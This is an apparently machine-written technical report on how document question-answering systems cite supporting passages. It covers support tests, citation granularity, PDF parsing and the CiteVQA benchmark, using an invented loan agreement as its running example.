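# Tracing answers to passages: evidence and citations in document question answering, and their use in law, medicine and finance

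## What it means for an answer to be traceable to a passage

Document question answering is the task of answering a question from one or more supplied documents, such as a contract, a patient's record or a set of machine manuals. Large language models do this in fluent prose, but some of what they write appears nowhere in the documents. The usual remedy is for the system to cite, for each part of its answer, the place in the documents that supports it, so that readers can check it. An answer is traceable if each citation leads to a definite place and the text there supports the statement.

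Much of the early work concerned answers from the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse through a text interface and save extracts from web pages as references, so that the people rating its answers could judge their accuracy without researching every question themselves. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with a verbatim quote, either from search results or from a single document that the user provided. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, defined a task in which a system answers a question and points to a supporting passage in a fixed collection. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, released ALCE, the first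 reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically. On one of its three question sets, even the best models left about half of their answers without full support. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted 28 relevant papers from 2023 and 96 from 2024, with "cite", "attribute" and "quote" as competing names for closely related work. Some recent systems link each claim to the exact words that support it, which is harder than naming a document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, found that the two small open models they tested were much better at picking the right document than at picking the right words inside it.

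### A loan agreement as an example

Take an invented loan agreement between a bank and a manufacturing company. Three of its provisions matter here.

- **Clause 1.1** (definitions): "Material Acquisition" means a purchase by the Borrower at a price above $50 million.
- **Clause 7.2(a)**: Except as clause 7.2(b) provides, the Borrower's debt must not exceed 3.50 times its earnings.
- **Clause 7.2(b)**: For the four quarters after a Material Acquisition, the cap is 4.00 times earnings.

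The company is about to buy a competitor for $40 million, and its finance director asks whether debt may reach 3.8 times earnings afterwards. Assume for now that nothing else in the agreement touches the cap. The answer is no, and it rests on three claims:

- **A.** The ordinary cap is 3.50.
- **B.** The cap rises to 4.00 for four quarters after a Material Acquisition.
- **C.** This purchase is not a Material Acquisition.

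No sentence in the agreement contains the answer. A reader has to combine two passages that may be a hundred pages apart with the purchase price, which comes from the question because the agreement does not mention this deal. Claim C is the easiest to miss because someone who reads only clause 7.2 sees that the company is making an acquisition, that the cap rises after acquisitions, and that 3.8 is below 4.00.

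### Two ways to give a model its sources

A model can cite only what it has received, unless another component adds the citations afterwards, so it matters how the document reaches the model. One way is to include the whole text with the question. This was impractical for long documents when GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4 accepted between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted up to 1.05 million tokens (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, 2026), enough for a long agreement with all its schedules.

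The other way is retrieval-augmented generation. The system cuts the documents into passages beforehand, searches for the passages that most resemble the question, and gives the model only those. This takes little computation and works for collections too large for any model to take in at once. But the answer then depends on what the search finds. For the finance director's question, a search would probably find both parts of clause 7.2, which share the words "debt" and "earnings" with the question. But it might well miss clause 1.1, which contains neither word. The model would then have to judge whether the purchase is a Material Acquisition without seeing the $50 million threshold.

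This weakness is general. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested search on 609 news articles, using questions that needed two to four separate facts. Search found at least one relevant passage far more often than it found all of them. Cutting a document into passages also separates them from its title, authors and headings, so a retrieved passage may not show which document it came from.

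Giving a model whole documents removes the search step, but the model must still find the right clause. Hamilton and colleagues compared the methods on 162 questions about three workshop machines, using two small OpenAI models. With all the manuals in the input, 73.1% of answers were correct, against 65.4% for the better of two search methods, but each question used 26 times as many tokens. A document's position in the input can also matter. When Yeginbergen and colleagues gave their models sets of five biomedical documents, 81.8% of the citations went to the first two.

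### Claims, passages and support

A claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. The answer "No" becomes a claim only when combined with its question, as in "The borrower may not let its debt reach 3.8 times earnings after a $40 million purchase." *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks research papers and answers about them into claims. These claims are meant to make a single assertion, stay faithful to the text they come from, make sense outside it, and be checkable against evidence.

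A passage is any stretch of a source that a citation points to, from a few words to a whole section. If an answer makes two claims and supports both with "see clause 7", that is a section-level citation, and the reader has to work out which words in the clause support which claim. A claim-level citation links one claim to the passage or passages that support it.

The usual test for support comes from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A claim s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" with the level of confidence the application demands. In this report, a passage supports a claim if a careful reader of the passage, in its context, would accept that the claim holds according to that passage.

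A claim has to be intelligible before anyone can apply the test. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the user asks how old he was when it came out and the system replies that he was 25. Because the reply alone tells a reader very little, they test a paraphrase that includes the context, namely that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. The paraphrase also needs a date, because the truth of some sentences changes over time. "The cap is 4.00," for example, can be true under the loan agreement in one quarter and false in the next.

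P may consist of several parts, and often has to. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) support the statement that Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km with two quotes, one identifying Ganymede as the largest moon and the other giving its diameter. Neither quote alone supports the whole statement. They also require that each quote be read in its original context, which guards against quoting a claim that the next sentence retracts.

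The test gives clear results for claims A and B about the loan. According to clause 7.2(a), the ordinary cap is 3.50, and according to clause 7.2(b), it rises to 4.00 for four quarters after a Material Acquisition. Claim C passes if it cites clause 1.1, once the reader compares $40 million with $50 million. It fails if it cites clause 7.2(b), because that clause contains the term "Material Acquisition" but no price. A citation is meant to save the reader from searching for the definition with the deciding number, even if that definition is arguably part of the clause's context and a lawyer would look it up.

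The hard part of the test is deciding how much a reader may add to the passage. Rashkin and colleagues list among their difficult cases a passage that gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to do the addition and know that these three films make up the trilogy. They had their own annotators read strictly, assuming nothing beyond what the text conveys. The annotators first read each answer without the source and decided whether they understood it, because people who can see the source may fill gaps in a vague answer without noticing. Then they saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the answer, which failed if even one detail was unsupported.

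### True, supported, relied on

Discussions of citations tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the claim is true, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the model relied on that passage when it wrote the claim.

An answer can be supported by a passage and still be false. Menick and colleagues report that GopherCite, asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, answered "wings" and quoted an article containing the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported, which in a sense it was. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by their quotes, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from their test and left the quality of the source to a separate judgement. Bohnet and colleagues consider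 this an advantage because raters can check an answer against a paragraph far more easily than against the facts about the world.

The gap is narrower with a contract, because the contract largely settles what the parties may do, but some gap remains. If the bank and the company signed an amendment last year that lowered the ordinary cap to 3.25, and nobody gave the amendment to the system, Claim A would pass the support test against clause 7.2(a) but would be false.

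Whether a model relied on a passage depends on what happened inside the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that receives a document stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited the document because it agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. A faithful citation points to a passage that the model relied on. Wallat and colleagues use the word more narrowly, requiring that the passage both support the claim and have a causal effect on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) also distinguishes support from reliance, calling an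 attribution corroborative if it identifies a source that supports the output and contributive if it identifies a source that influenced it.

Unfaithful citations are common enough to matter, though estimates vary. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one in seven citations were unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Wallat and colleagues tested a different model and found that as many as 57% were unfaithful in one condition.

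A reader checking a single claim mostly doesn't need to know whether the model relied on the passage it cites. If the finance director opens clause 1.1 and finds the $50 million threshold, claim C stands, however the model came by it. Reliance matters for the answers that nobody checks. A model that works from its memory of typical loan agreements will do well as long as the agreement is typical. If the agreement sets the threshold at $30 million, the model may still treat a $40 million purchase as below the threshold and cite the clause that shows otherwise. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar problem when they planted statements that conflicted with what models had learned in training. The models became much less able to give a right answer together with the right evidence. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be so intricate that even a reader who checks may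 be unable to settle the matter from the passage alone.

### Right answers with bad citations, and the reverse

A reader cannot tell from an answer whether the system relied on the passages it cites. Given the document and enough time, though, the reader can judge both the answer and its citations. There are four possible combinations of these two judgements.

| | The cited passages support the claims | The cited passage does not support the claim |
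|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "No. The ordinary cap is 3.50 (clause 7.2(a)). It rises to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b)), and a $40 million purchase is not one (clause 1.1)." | "No. A $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b))." |
| **Wrong answer** | "Yes. The cap rises to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b))." | "Yes. A $40 million purchase is a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b))." |

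A right answer with a citation that does not support it is called a misgrounded answer, a known failure of AI tools for legal research. A test that checks only answers counts it as correct, but a reader who follows the citation finds no support and may distrust a correct answer. In the bottom right cell, where the answer is wrong, an unsupportive citation is useful because anyone who looks up clause 7.2(b) will notice that it contains no price and question the answer.

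The bottom left cell is the case that can mislead a reader. Claim B is true and clause 7.2(b) supports it, so the citation checks out. But the answer also assumes the reverse of claim C. It never states this assumption, so checking its citations one by one cannot reveal the mistake.

To distinguish these cases, Banerjee and colleagues score the answer and the evidence separately and then jointly. One of their questions asks which character in a long text cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. The answer is Stuart, because line 1,284 mentions that he has been vegan for years. A model that answers "Stuart" but cites some other line gets credit for the answer but none on the joint score, which requires both the answer and the evidence to be correct.

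They also found that models often cite too little when an answer needs two facts from different places. In the loan example, a model might answer, "No, the cap is 3.50 (clause 7.2(a))." The answer is right and the clause supports its one claim. But the finance director, who has probably heard that acquisitions raise the cap, cannot tell from this answer why this one does not.

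## Choosing how much text each citation covers

Designers of citation systems have to choose two sizes. The first is how much of the answer each citation covers, which can be the whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. The second is how much of the source each citation points to, which can range from a whole document to a few words. Researchers use "fine-grained citation" for both, but each size can change without the other. A system could cite every claim separately but point to all of section 7 each time. It could also cite three exact sentences with one marker at the end of a long answer, leaving the reader to match sentences to claims.

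Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *LAQuer* how much reading each choice saves. Using news summaries for which people had marked the source words behind each statement, they calculated the average number of characters a reader must read to check one summary sentence or one fact within it.

| Size of the cited passage | Characters to read per sentence checked | Characters to read per fact checked |
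|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 7,227 | 4,680 |
| Whole sentences | 485 | 279 |
| Exact words | 231 | 128 |

Citing shorter passages from the source accounts for most of the reduction in reading. Citing source sentences instead of whole documents cuts the reading by a factor of about 15, and trimming those sentences to the exact words roughly halves what remains. Citing each fact in the answer separately, instead of each sentence, cuts the reading by 35% to 45%.

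### Section-level and claim-level citation on the loan agreement

Suppose the system answers the finance director with "No, debt may not reach 3.8 times earnings after this purchase (sections 1 and 7)." Every relevant clause is in those two sections, so the citation passes the support test. But if the sections total 12,000 words, the director would need 50 minutes to read them at 240 words a minute. A claim-level answer cites one passage for each of claims A, B and C. Reading all three passages takes a minute and a half if each is a 120-word paragraph, or half a minute if each is a 40-word sentence.

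Few finance directors would read for 50 minutes. They would skim the headings or search for "acquisition", which is work the citation was meant to save them. When skimming, they can easily miss the definition in clause 1.1. Contracts also take longer to read than ordinary prose, but that lengthens all three times in proportion. Moving from sections to paragraphs saves 48.5 minutes, and moving from paragraphs to sentences saves one more. A reader who has to look up a term outside the sentence will quickly use up that last minute.

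Section-level scores can also overstate how precisely a system cites. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about regulations on whether they cite the right article and whether they cite the exact paragraph or item. Several systems that did well on articles did worse on exact provisions. A buyer therefore learns little from a section-level score about whether a product can find a specific clause, such as 7.2(b).

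### Citation markers inside a sentence

Answers usually put all their citation markers at the end of a sentence. *ALiiCE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this is ambiguous, using a sentence that says cups can be made of glass or plastic, followed by three markers. A reader cannot tell whether all three sources cover both materials or only plastic. Putting the first marker after "glass" and the other two after "plastic" removes the ambiguity. The loan answer is also clearer with a marker after each claim: "The cap is 3.50 (clause 7.2(a)), rising to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition (clause 7.2(b)), which a $40 million purchase is not (clause 1.1)."

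Human writers often place citations inside sentences. Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, sampled 100,000 Wikipedia articles and found such citations in 85% of them, more often in the popular ones. They then built a dataset of 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with these citations and tested several models on it. GPT-4 placed at most about one citation inside a sentence for every four sentences it wrote, and GPT-3.5 placed fewer than one for every ten. Xu and colleagues also found few such citations in the output of those two models, and more in the output of the small open model Llama 3 8B.

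After training on 4,000 examples, two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, put many more citation markers inside sentences. Llama 2's cited sources also supported its text more often, by 8 to 14 percentage points, but support hardly changed for Vicuna. A model can therefore learn where to put markers without learning which source to cite. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the shortage of markers may have eased since.

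### Letting the reader pick the claim

The designers of any fixed scheme have to guess which claims a reader will want to check. Hirsch and colleagues propose letting the reader select words in the finished answer, and the system then looks up the source for those words alone.

For each lookup, the system first rewrites the selected words so that they make sense alone, then searches the documents for words that support the rewritten sentence. In an answer about labelling genetically modified food, for instance, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating." In the loan example, a director might select "which a $40 million purchase is not". Those words don't include the term "Material Acquisition", so without the rewriting step, nothing in them would direct the search to the definition.

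Hirsch and colleagues simulated the readers by having GPT-4o split each text into facts, about 2.6 per sentence. When the system answered questions without any earlier citations to narrow the search, the lookup cut the text to check from about 4,600 words to 38, not counting common words such as "the". But in a small check by hand, the short extracts supported 60% of the facts in these answers, compared with 91% for the full documents. For news summaries, the figures were 39% and 92%. The extracts often left out what the document as a whole was about. In a text on Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings, the system found the passage listing the issues but nothing to show that the hearings were for the Supreme Court.

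The method also works only if the answer includes the claim the reader needs to check. The wrong answer "Yes, the cap rises to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition" leaves out the claim that this purchase is a Material Acquisition, so the director can't highlight it.

### What a single sentence leaves out

The missing Supreme Court is an example of a general problem with short passages. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, discuss a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer gives the year, 1981, and then lists threats to "the reef", such as coral bleaching and pollution. More than half of the sentence is irrelevant, and it doesn't name the reef. Chen and colleagues would cite only its opening phrase and an earlier clause that names the reef. Half of the 800 examples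 they annotated need several separate pieces of text, but they chose that proportion themselves, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises.

Passages can also omit the units of the numbers they contain. In the tables that *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examines, 67.4% of the 800-character passages containing numbers gave no unit. A reader sent to such a passage would see "412" and not know whether it meant thousands or millions.

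Citing clause 7.2(b) alone has the same weakness, because a reader who hasn't seen clause 1.1 may mistake a $40 million purchase for a Material Acquisition. No paragraph contains both clauses, so a longer passage would not help much and the reader needs a second one.

Current models also make this mistake. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, while another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. When Wu and Xiao searched contracts for relevant passages, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets included the definition. In questions about invented vocabularies,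 GPT-6-astra was wrong 36.5% of the time without the definitions when a source had redefined a common word, compared with 4.2% when the word had its usual meaning.

Their exact rates for contracts are less certain because a model drafted the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. Supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors on real contracts. Wu and Xiao tested answers, not citations, but a person who opens only clause 7.2(b) is in the same position as their models.

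A system could look for the smallest set of sentences that is enough to produce the answer, rather than choose a size in advance. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) test a set by giving the model only those sentences and asking the question again. The set is sufficient if the model gives an equivalent answer, and minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. This guarantees that at least that model can produce the answer from the cited text.

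But the minimal set can omit text the reader needs. A model given only clause 7.2(a) would probably still say no, so the minimal set might leave out both the exception and the definition. People also cite too little. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 230 reasoning steps that did not follow from the premises their human writers had cited. Of these, 83% did follow from the problem's full set of premises.

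### An experiment on passage size

If short passages lose context, models may cite better when the passages are longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested this with 585 questions about long English documents and four open models ranging in size from 8 to 120 billion parameters. They divided each document into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered in a series of statements, each followed by the numbers of its supporting units. The models always had the complete document, so only the numbering changed between conditions. They produced 60,976 statements in all.

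Large units have an advantage because citing one eight-sentence unit gives a model eight sentences of possible support. To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues grouped the statements by the total number of sentences cited and compared only statements in the same range, such as 8 to 15 sentences. Four ranges and four models gave 16 comparisons. A model judge scored each statement for citation precision (the share of cited units that bear on the claim) and citation recall (how fully the cited units together support it), and the two were combined into a single score between 0 and 1.

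In all 16 comparisons, the best unit was larger than the smallest available. It was 4 or 8 sentences long in 12 of them and 16 or 32 in the other 4. The median gain over the smallest unit was 40%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model citing 8 to 15 sentences, the score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with eight-sentence units.

The correctness of the answers hardly changed. Over all statements, moving from single sentences to the unit with the best citation score changed it by between -2.3% and +4.4%, depending on the model. Correctness fell by 14% to 22% for three of the models within the range of 16 to 31 cited sentences, but that breakdown is rough because each answer counts in every range where it has a statement.

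The best size depended on the task. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, it was usually 16 sentences in summaries of government reports, which draw on long continuous passages. It was 4 in answers to questions that combine facts from separate Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues also chose one size for each kind of task using half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. This raised the combined score by 23% on average over single sentences, and a builder can try it with little effort.

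The size of the unit also changed which model looked best. In that range, the 120-billion-parameter model ranked last of the four with two-sentence units and first with sixteen-sentence units. A benchmark that uses only one unit size may therefore rank systems differently than it would with another size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that citing a single sentence separates it from the surrounding sentences that a claim depends on. In their example, one sentence names a man, Alberic III, and the sentences after it contain the relationship that the answer states. The model answers correctly but cites only the sentence with the name. This explanation fits the reef and clause 7.2(b) examples, but the experiment did not test the cause directly.

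### How far to trust the result

Part of the gain may come from the scoring. Suppose a claim rests on three sentences in a run of eight. If the model cites the eight sentences as separate units, three of the eight are relevant and precision is 0.38. If it cites them as one unit, that unit is relevant and precision is 1, although the reader sees the same text in both cases.

The judge assessed all the cited text together when scoring recall, so recall does not have this problem. For statements citing 4 to 15 sentences, recall was highest with units of one or two sentences in seven of the eight comparisons, and the improvement for these statements came from precision. Wang and colleagues reply that lenient scoring cannot explain why recall peaked below the largest available unit in 15 of the 16 comparisons. That is good evidence against very large units, but it doesn't show that a paragraph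 supports a claim better than well-chosen sentences do.

Comparing citations that cover equal amounts of text also mixes different kinds of claim. When units are eight sentences long, a simple claim that needs only one sentence falls in the 8-to-15-sentence range. With single-sentence units, a statement reaches that range only if the model cites at least eight of them, which probably happens when the claim is harder or the model is unsure. The comparison excluded statements citing exactly one sentence because no larger unit can match that length. Claims A, B and C about the loan each cite one sentence, so the experiment provides the least evidence about claims like these, where sentence citations should work best.

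It does show that these models did badly at citing individual sentences when a claim needed more than a few of them. In the 8-to-15-sentence range, they gave the reader about nine separate sentences to check per statement, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant.

The study has other limits. The judge's combined score exactly matched the human annotators' score on 81% of 200 statements, which is decent but leaves room for error. Because the models always had the complete document, the results don't show what happens when a search misses a passage. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on current frontier models. Larger models often gained more from larger units, so it would be risky to assume either that newer models still have the problem or that they no longer do.

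An older experiment in *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) seems to point the other way, but the citations in both of its conditions were about the length of a paragraph. The model GLM-4 scored 65.4 out of 100 when citing numbered sentences and 51.6 when citing fixed blocks of 128 tokens, which often cut sentences in half. It could cite a range, such as sentences 6 to 8, and the judge treated the range as one passage, whereas Wang and colleagues count each unit in a range separately. Its sentence citations averaged 169 tokens, longer than the blocks. GLM-4 therefore did better when it could choose where a paragraph-length passage began and ended.

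### Citing a paragraph and highlighting a sentence

The unit of text a system shows the reader can differ from the unit the model cited. For example, the model could cite a paragraph, and the system could highlight the sentence that settles the claim. The director would read the 40 highlighted words first and have the other 80 in view if something was unclear.

On the model's side, the best evidence comes from another test by Zhang and colleagues, in which GLM-4 wrote an answer, picked supporting blocks of 128 tokens, and then picked sentences from those blocks and their neighbours. These citations scored 65.8 and averaged 89 tokens. Citing whole blocks scored 63.8, and picking from individually retrieved sentences scored 62.8. The differences are small and come from one old model, but they suggest that choosing a paragraph first and then narrowing it down needn't make the citation worse.

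*HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting helped people check model answers faster, and cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. When Wang and colleagues annotated their 200 statements, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences to judge a claim. With citations of 16 or more sentences, most of their effort went into finding the relevant part. This was their impression, and they did not time the work. A builder would want an experiment that compares a highlighted paragraph with an unhighlighted one and with a sentence on its own, measuring both the quality of the model's citations and the reader's speed and accuracy, but nobody seems to have run one.

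The unit a system searches can also differ from the units it shows and highlights. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) compares ways of splitting legal texts before a search. Searching individual sentences or numbered items found about three times as many relevant provisions per 1,000 words retrieved as searching 100-word blocks. A system could search by numbered item, show the surrounding paragraph and highlight a sentence.

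Clause 1.1 is still far from clause 7.2(b), so the system has to fetch the distant text and attach it, as *Beyond Top-K* does for tables. Its method searches up to 200 preceding lines for the row that gives the unit and copies that row to the top of the passage. With 2,000-character passages, this cut the share of passages that contained numbers but no unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. A contract system could do the same with the definitions of capitalized terms. If the director opened the citation to clause 7.2(b), the definition of "Material Acquisition" would appear beneath it, with "$50 million" highlighted.

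## Making places in a document citable

A citation to clause 7.2(b) is useful only if clicking it takes the reader to that clause, so the clause needs an address that software can open. Web pages usually mark where each paragraph and heading starts, but contracts, medical records and annual reports mostly arrive as PDFs. A PDF is closer to a list of instructions for drawing characters at particular points on a page. Many PDFs don't record where a paragraph or column ends, and a scanned one may contain only images.

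### From a PDF to an address

A program called a parser does most of the conversion. It first extracts the text. A PDF exported from a word processor already contains the characters, while a scan needs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from an image. The parser then restores the reading order, since a PDF can list its characters in any order, and works out where columns, page headers and footnotes belong. Next it splits the text into units such as paragraphs and tables, whose size the designer chooses. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) ran the open-source parser MinerU on 440 PDFs with a median length of 34 pages and got a median of 388 units per document.

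Finally, the system gives each unit an identifier and stores its location. The record for clause 7.2(b) might look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| File | The signed agreement, with a fingerprint computed from the file's contents |
| Identifier | Unit 1231 |
| Label for the reader | Clause 7.2(b) |
| Page | 112th page of the file (printed number 104) |
| Characters | 83 characters, starting at character 280,412 of the extracted text |
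| Rectangle | Left 120, top 410, right 880, bottom 445, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 |
| Text | "For the four quarters after a Material Acquisition, the cap is 4.00 times earnings." |

The clause number is a poor identifier because an amendment can renumber clauses, and another agreement will have its own clause 7.2(b). Page numbers also cause errors if one part of the system counts pages from the start of the file and another uses the printed numbers. Every citation to this agreement would then open eight pages away from its target.

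Character positions let the system highlight exact words, but they can't locate a chart, which has no characters to count. A rectangle can mark anything visible, and relative coordinates keep it in place when the reader zooms in. A clause that runs over a page break needs two rectangles. Storing the cited text lets the software check that the location still contains the same words before it opens the page.

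### What the reader sees when parsing fails

*ParseBench-2* (2026) lists errors that a parser can make, including wrong digits, dropped paragraphs, flipped negations and values swapped between clauses. Many common quality scores miss these errors, so a parser's high score is weak evidence that its text is safe to cite.

In a scanned document, OCR might misread the cap in clause 7.2(b) as 4.60 instead of 4.00. If the citation opens an image of the page, the finance director sees 4.00 and notices that the answer is wrong. If it opens the extracted text, the director sees 4.60, which matches the answer, and has no reason to doubt it. A viewer should therefore show the original page. Recent parsers still make many errors on difficult pages. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), FireRed-OCR's text error, roughly the share of the text that needs correcting, rose from 16% on clean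 pages to 29% on real-world ones, and DeepSeek-OCR-2's rose from 22% to 54%.

If a parser reads straight across a page with two columns, it joins part of a clause in one column to part of a clause in the other. A reader who clicks the citation then sees a highlight that stretches over both columns or covers scattered fragments. The joined text can also form a plausible sentence that appears nowhere in the document.

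A parser can put a footnote in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page, or merge a footnote marker with a number, so that "3.50" followed by a superscript 2 becomes "3.502". A reader who checks the citation can see that the number in the answer differs from the one on the page. The error is harder to notice when the parser separates a footnote from the sentence it qualifies, because the citation opens the right sentence and the numbers match, but the exception at the bottom of the page isn't highlighted.

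A number in a table means little without its row and column headings. If the parser shifts a column, the answer may give last year's figure as this year's, and a reader who clicks the citation will see a highlighted table that contains that figure. Tables remain hard even for models that process images of the page. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models images of the right pages, then added hand-made transcriptions of the tables, which raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points.

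Revising a document can break citations to it or make them misleading. If the parties insert a paragraph before clause 7.2(b), every later character position shifts and the highlight starts partway through another sentence. If they only change 4.00 to 3.75, the highlight lands in the right place, but an answer that was correct for the old version looks wrong. A system can avoid both problems by keeping the cited version and comparing its fingerprint with that of the current version. When it finds a newer version, it can search there for the stored text and tell the reader if the wording has changed.

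### CiteVQA and its joint score

Parsed pages also make it possible to test whether a model can point to its evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, requires both an answer and rectangles around the evidence for it. Its 1,897 questions cover 711 PDFs in English or Chinese, with an average length of 40.6 pages. Just over half of the questions concern a single document, and the others come with several.

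Models did most of the construction. MinerU divided the PDFs into elements, each a complete paragraph, table, figure or note. A Gemini model then gathered related elements, and models wrote questions and answers from them. A further check removed questions that a model could answer without seeing any document.

To find which elements an answer depends on, Ma and colleagues masked one element at a time and asked a model the question again. They marked an element as crucial if the model failed without it, and discarded questions for which no single element was crucial.

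This method can miss evidence that a reader needs. Like the minimal sets that Lin and colleagues look for, it would probably leave out clause 7.2(b), because a model can answer "no" without seeing the exception. It also misses a fact that the document states twice, because masking one copy leaves the other visible. Still, experts who audited 200 of the questions rated the crucial evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

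A model judge grades the answer from 0 to 5 and separately grades how well the cited regions support it. Ma and colleagues' joint score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, is the share of questions for which the answer gets at least 4 and the citation either gets at least 4 for support or matches at least 60% of the crucial elements. Two rectangles match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. For example, two equal rectangles just match when one is shifted down from the other by a third of its height.

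Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives results for eight of them.

| Model | Answer grade (out of 100) | Crucial pages cited (%) | Crucial elements matched (%) | Joint score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
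| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus score nearly the same on answers alone, but their joint scores for answers and citations are 76.0, 59.0 and 17.5. The answer score is an average grade that includes partial credit, so the difference between a model's answer score and its joint score only roughly measures how many of its right answers had bad citations.

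One of the questions was what a technical lead and a programmer would cost per hour if a contract were extended for every optional year. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but its rectangle enclosed a different pricing table, which starts at $145. A manager who clicked that citation would reasonably conclude the answer was wrong.

Changing files have also affected the benchmark, because Ma and colleagues distribute links to the PDFs instead of copies. When Liu and colleagues checked the 987 single-document questions, they had to drop 268. For 117 of these, the link was dead or did not lead to a valid PDF, and for 131 the expected text was not at the recorded location. By November, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) could still get the PDFs for 1,175 of the 1,897 questions, which they used in *AttriSwarm*.

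### Bad coordinates or the wrong evidence

Ma and colleagues argue that low joint scores come mainly from models choosing the wrong evidence, rather than choosing the right evidence and putting the rectangle in the wrong place. They sorted each model's failures and found that only 1% to 5% were imprecise rectangles around the right element. In 35% to 52% of failures, the model cited the wrong page or the wrong element. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

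But these categories can't fully separate the two causes. A two-line clause takes up about 3% of a page's height, so a rectangle that is off by that much vertically misses it completely and counts as a wrong element. An answer with no rectangle at all counts as a wrong page. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answers correctly but cites regions that are blank or cut off. The model is unlikely to have chosen a blank region as evidence.

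The prompt may have made the problem worse. It defines x as the horizontal position and y as the vertical one, but its worked example gives a table caption a rectangle 14 units wide and 306 units tall, which fits a line of text only if x and y are swapped. A model that copied the example would put its rectangles in the wrong place, though it is unclear how often this happened.

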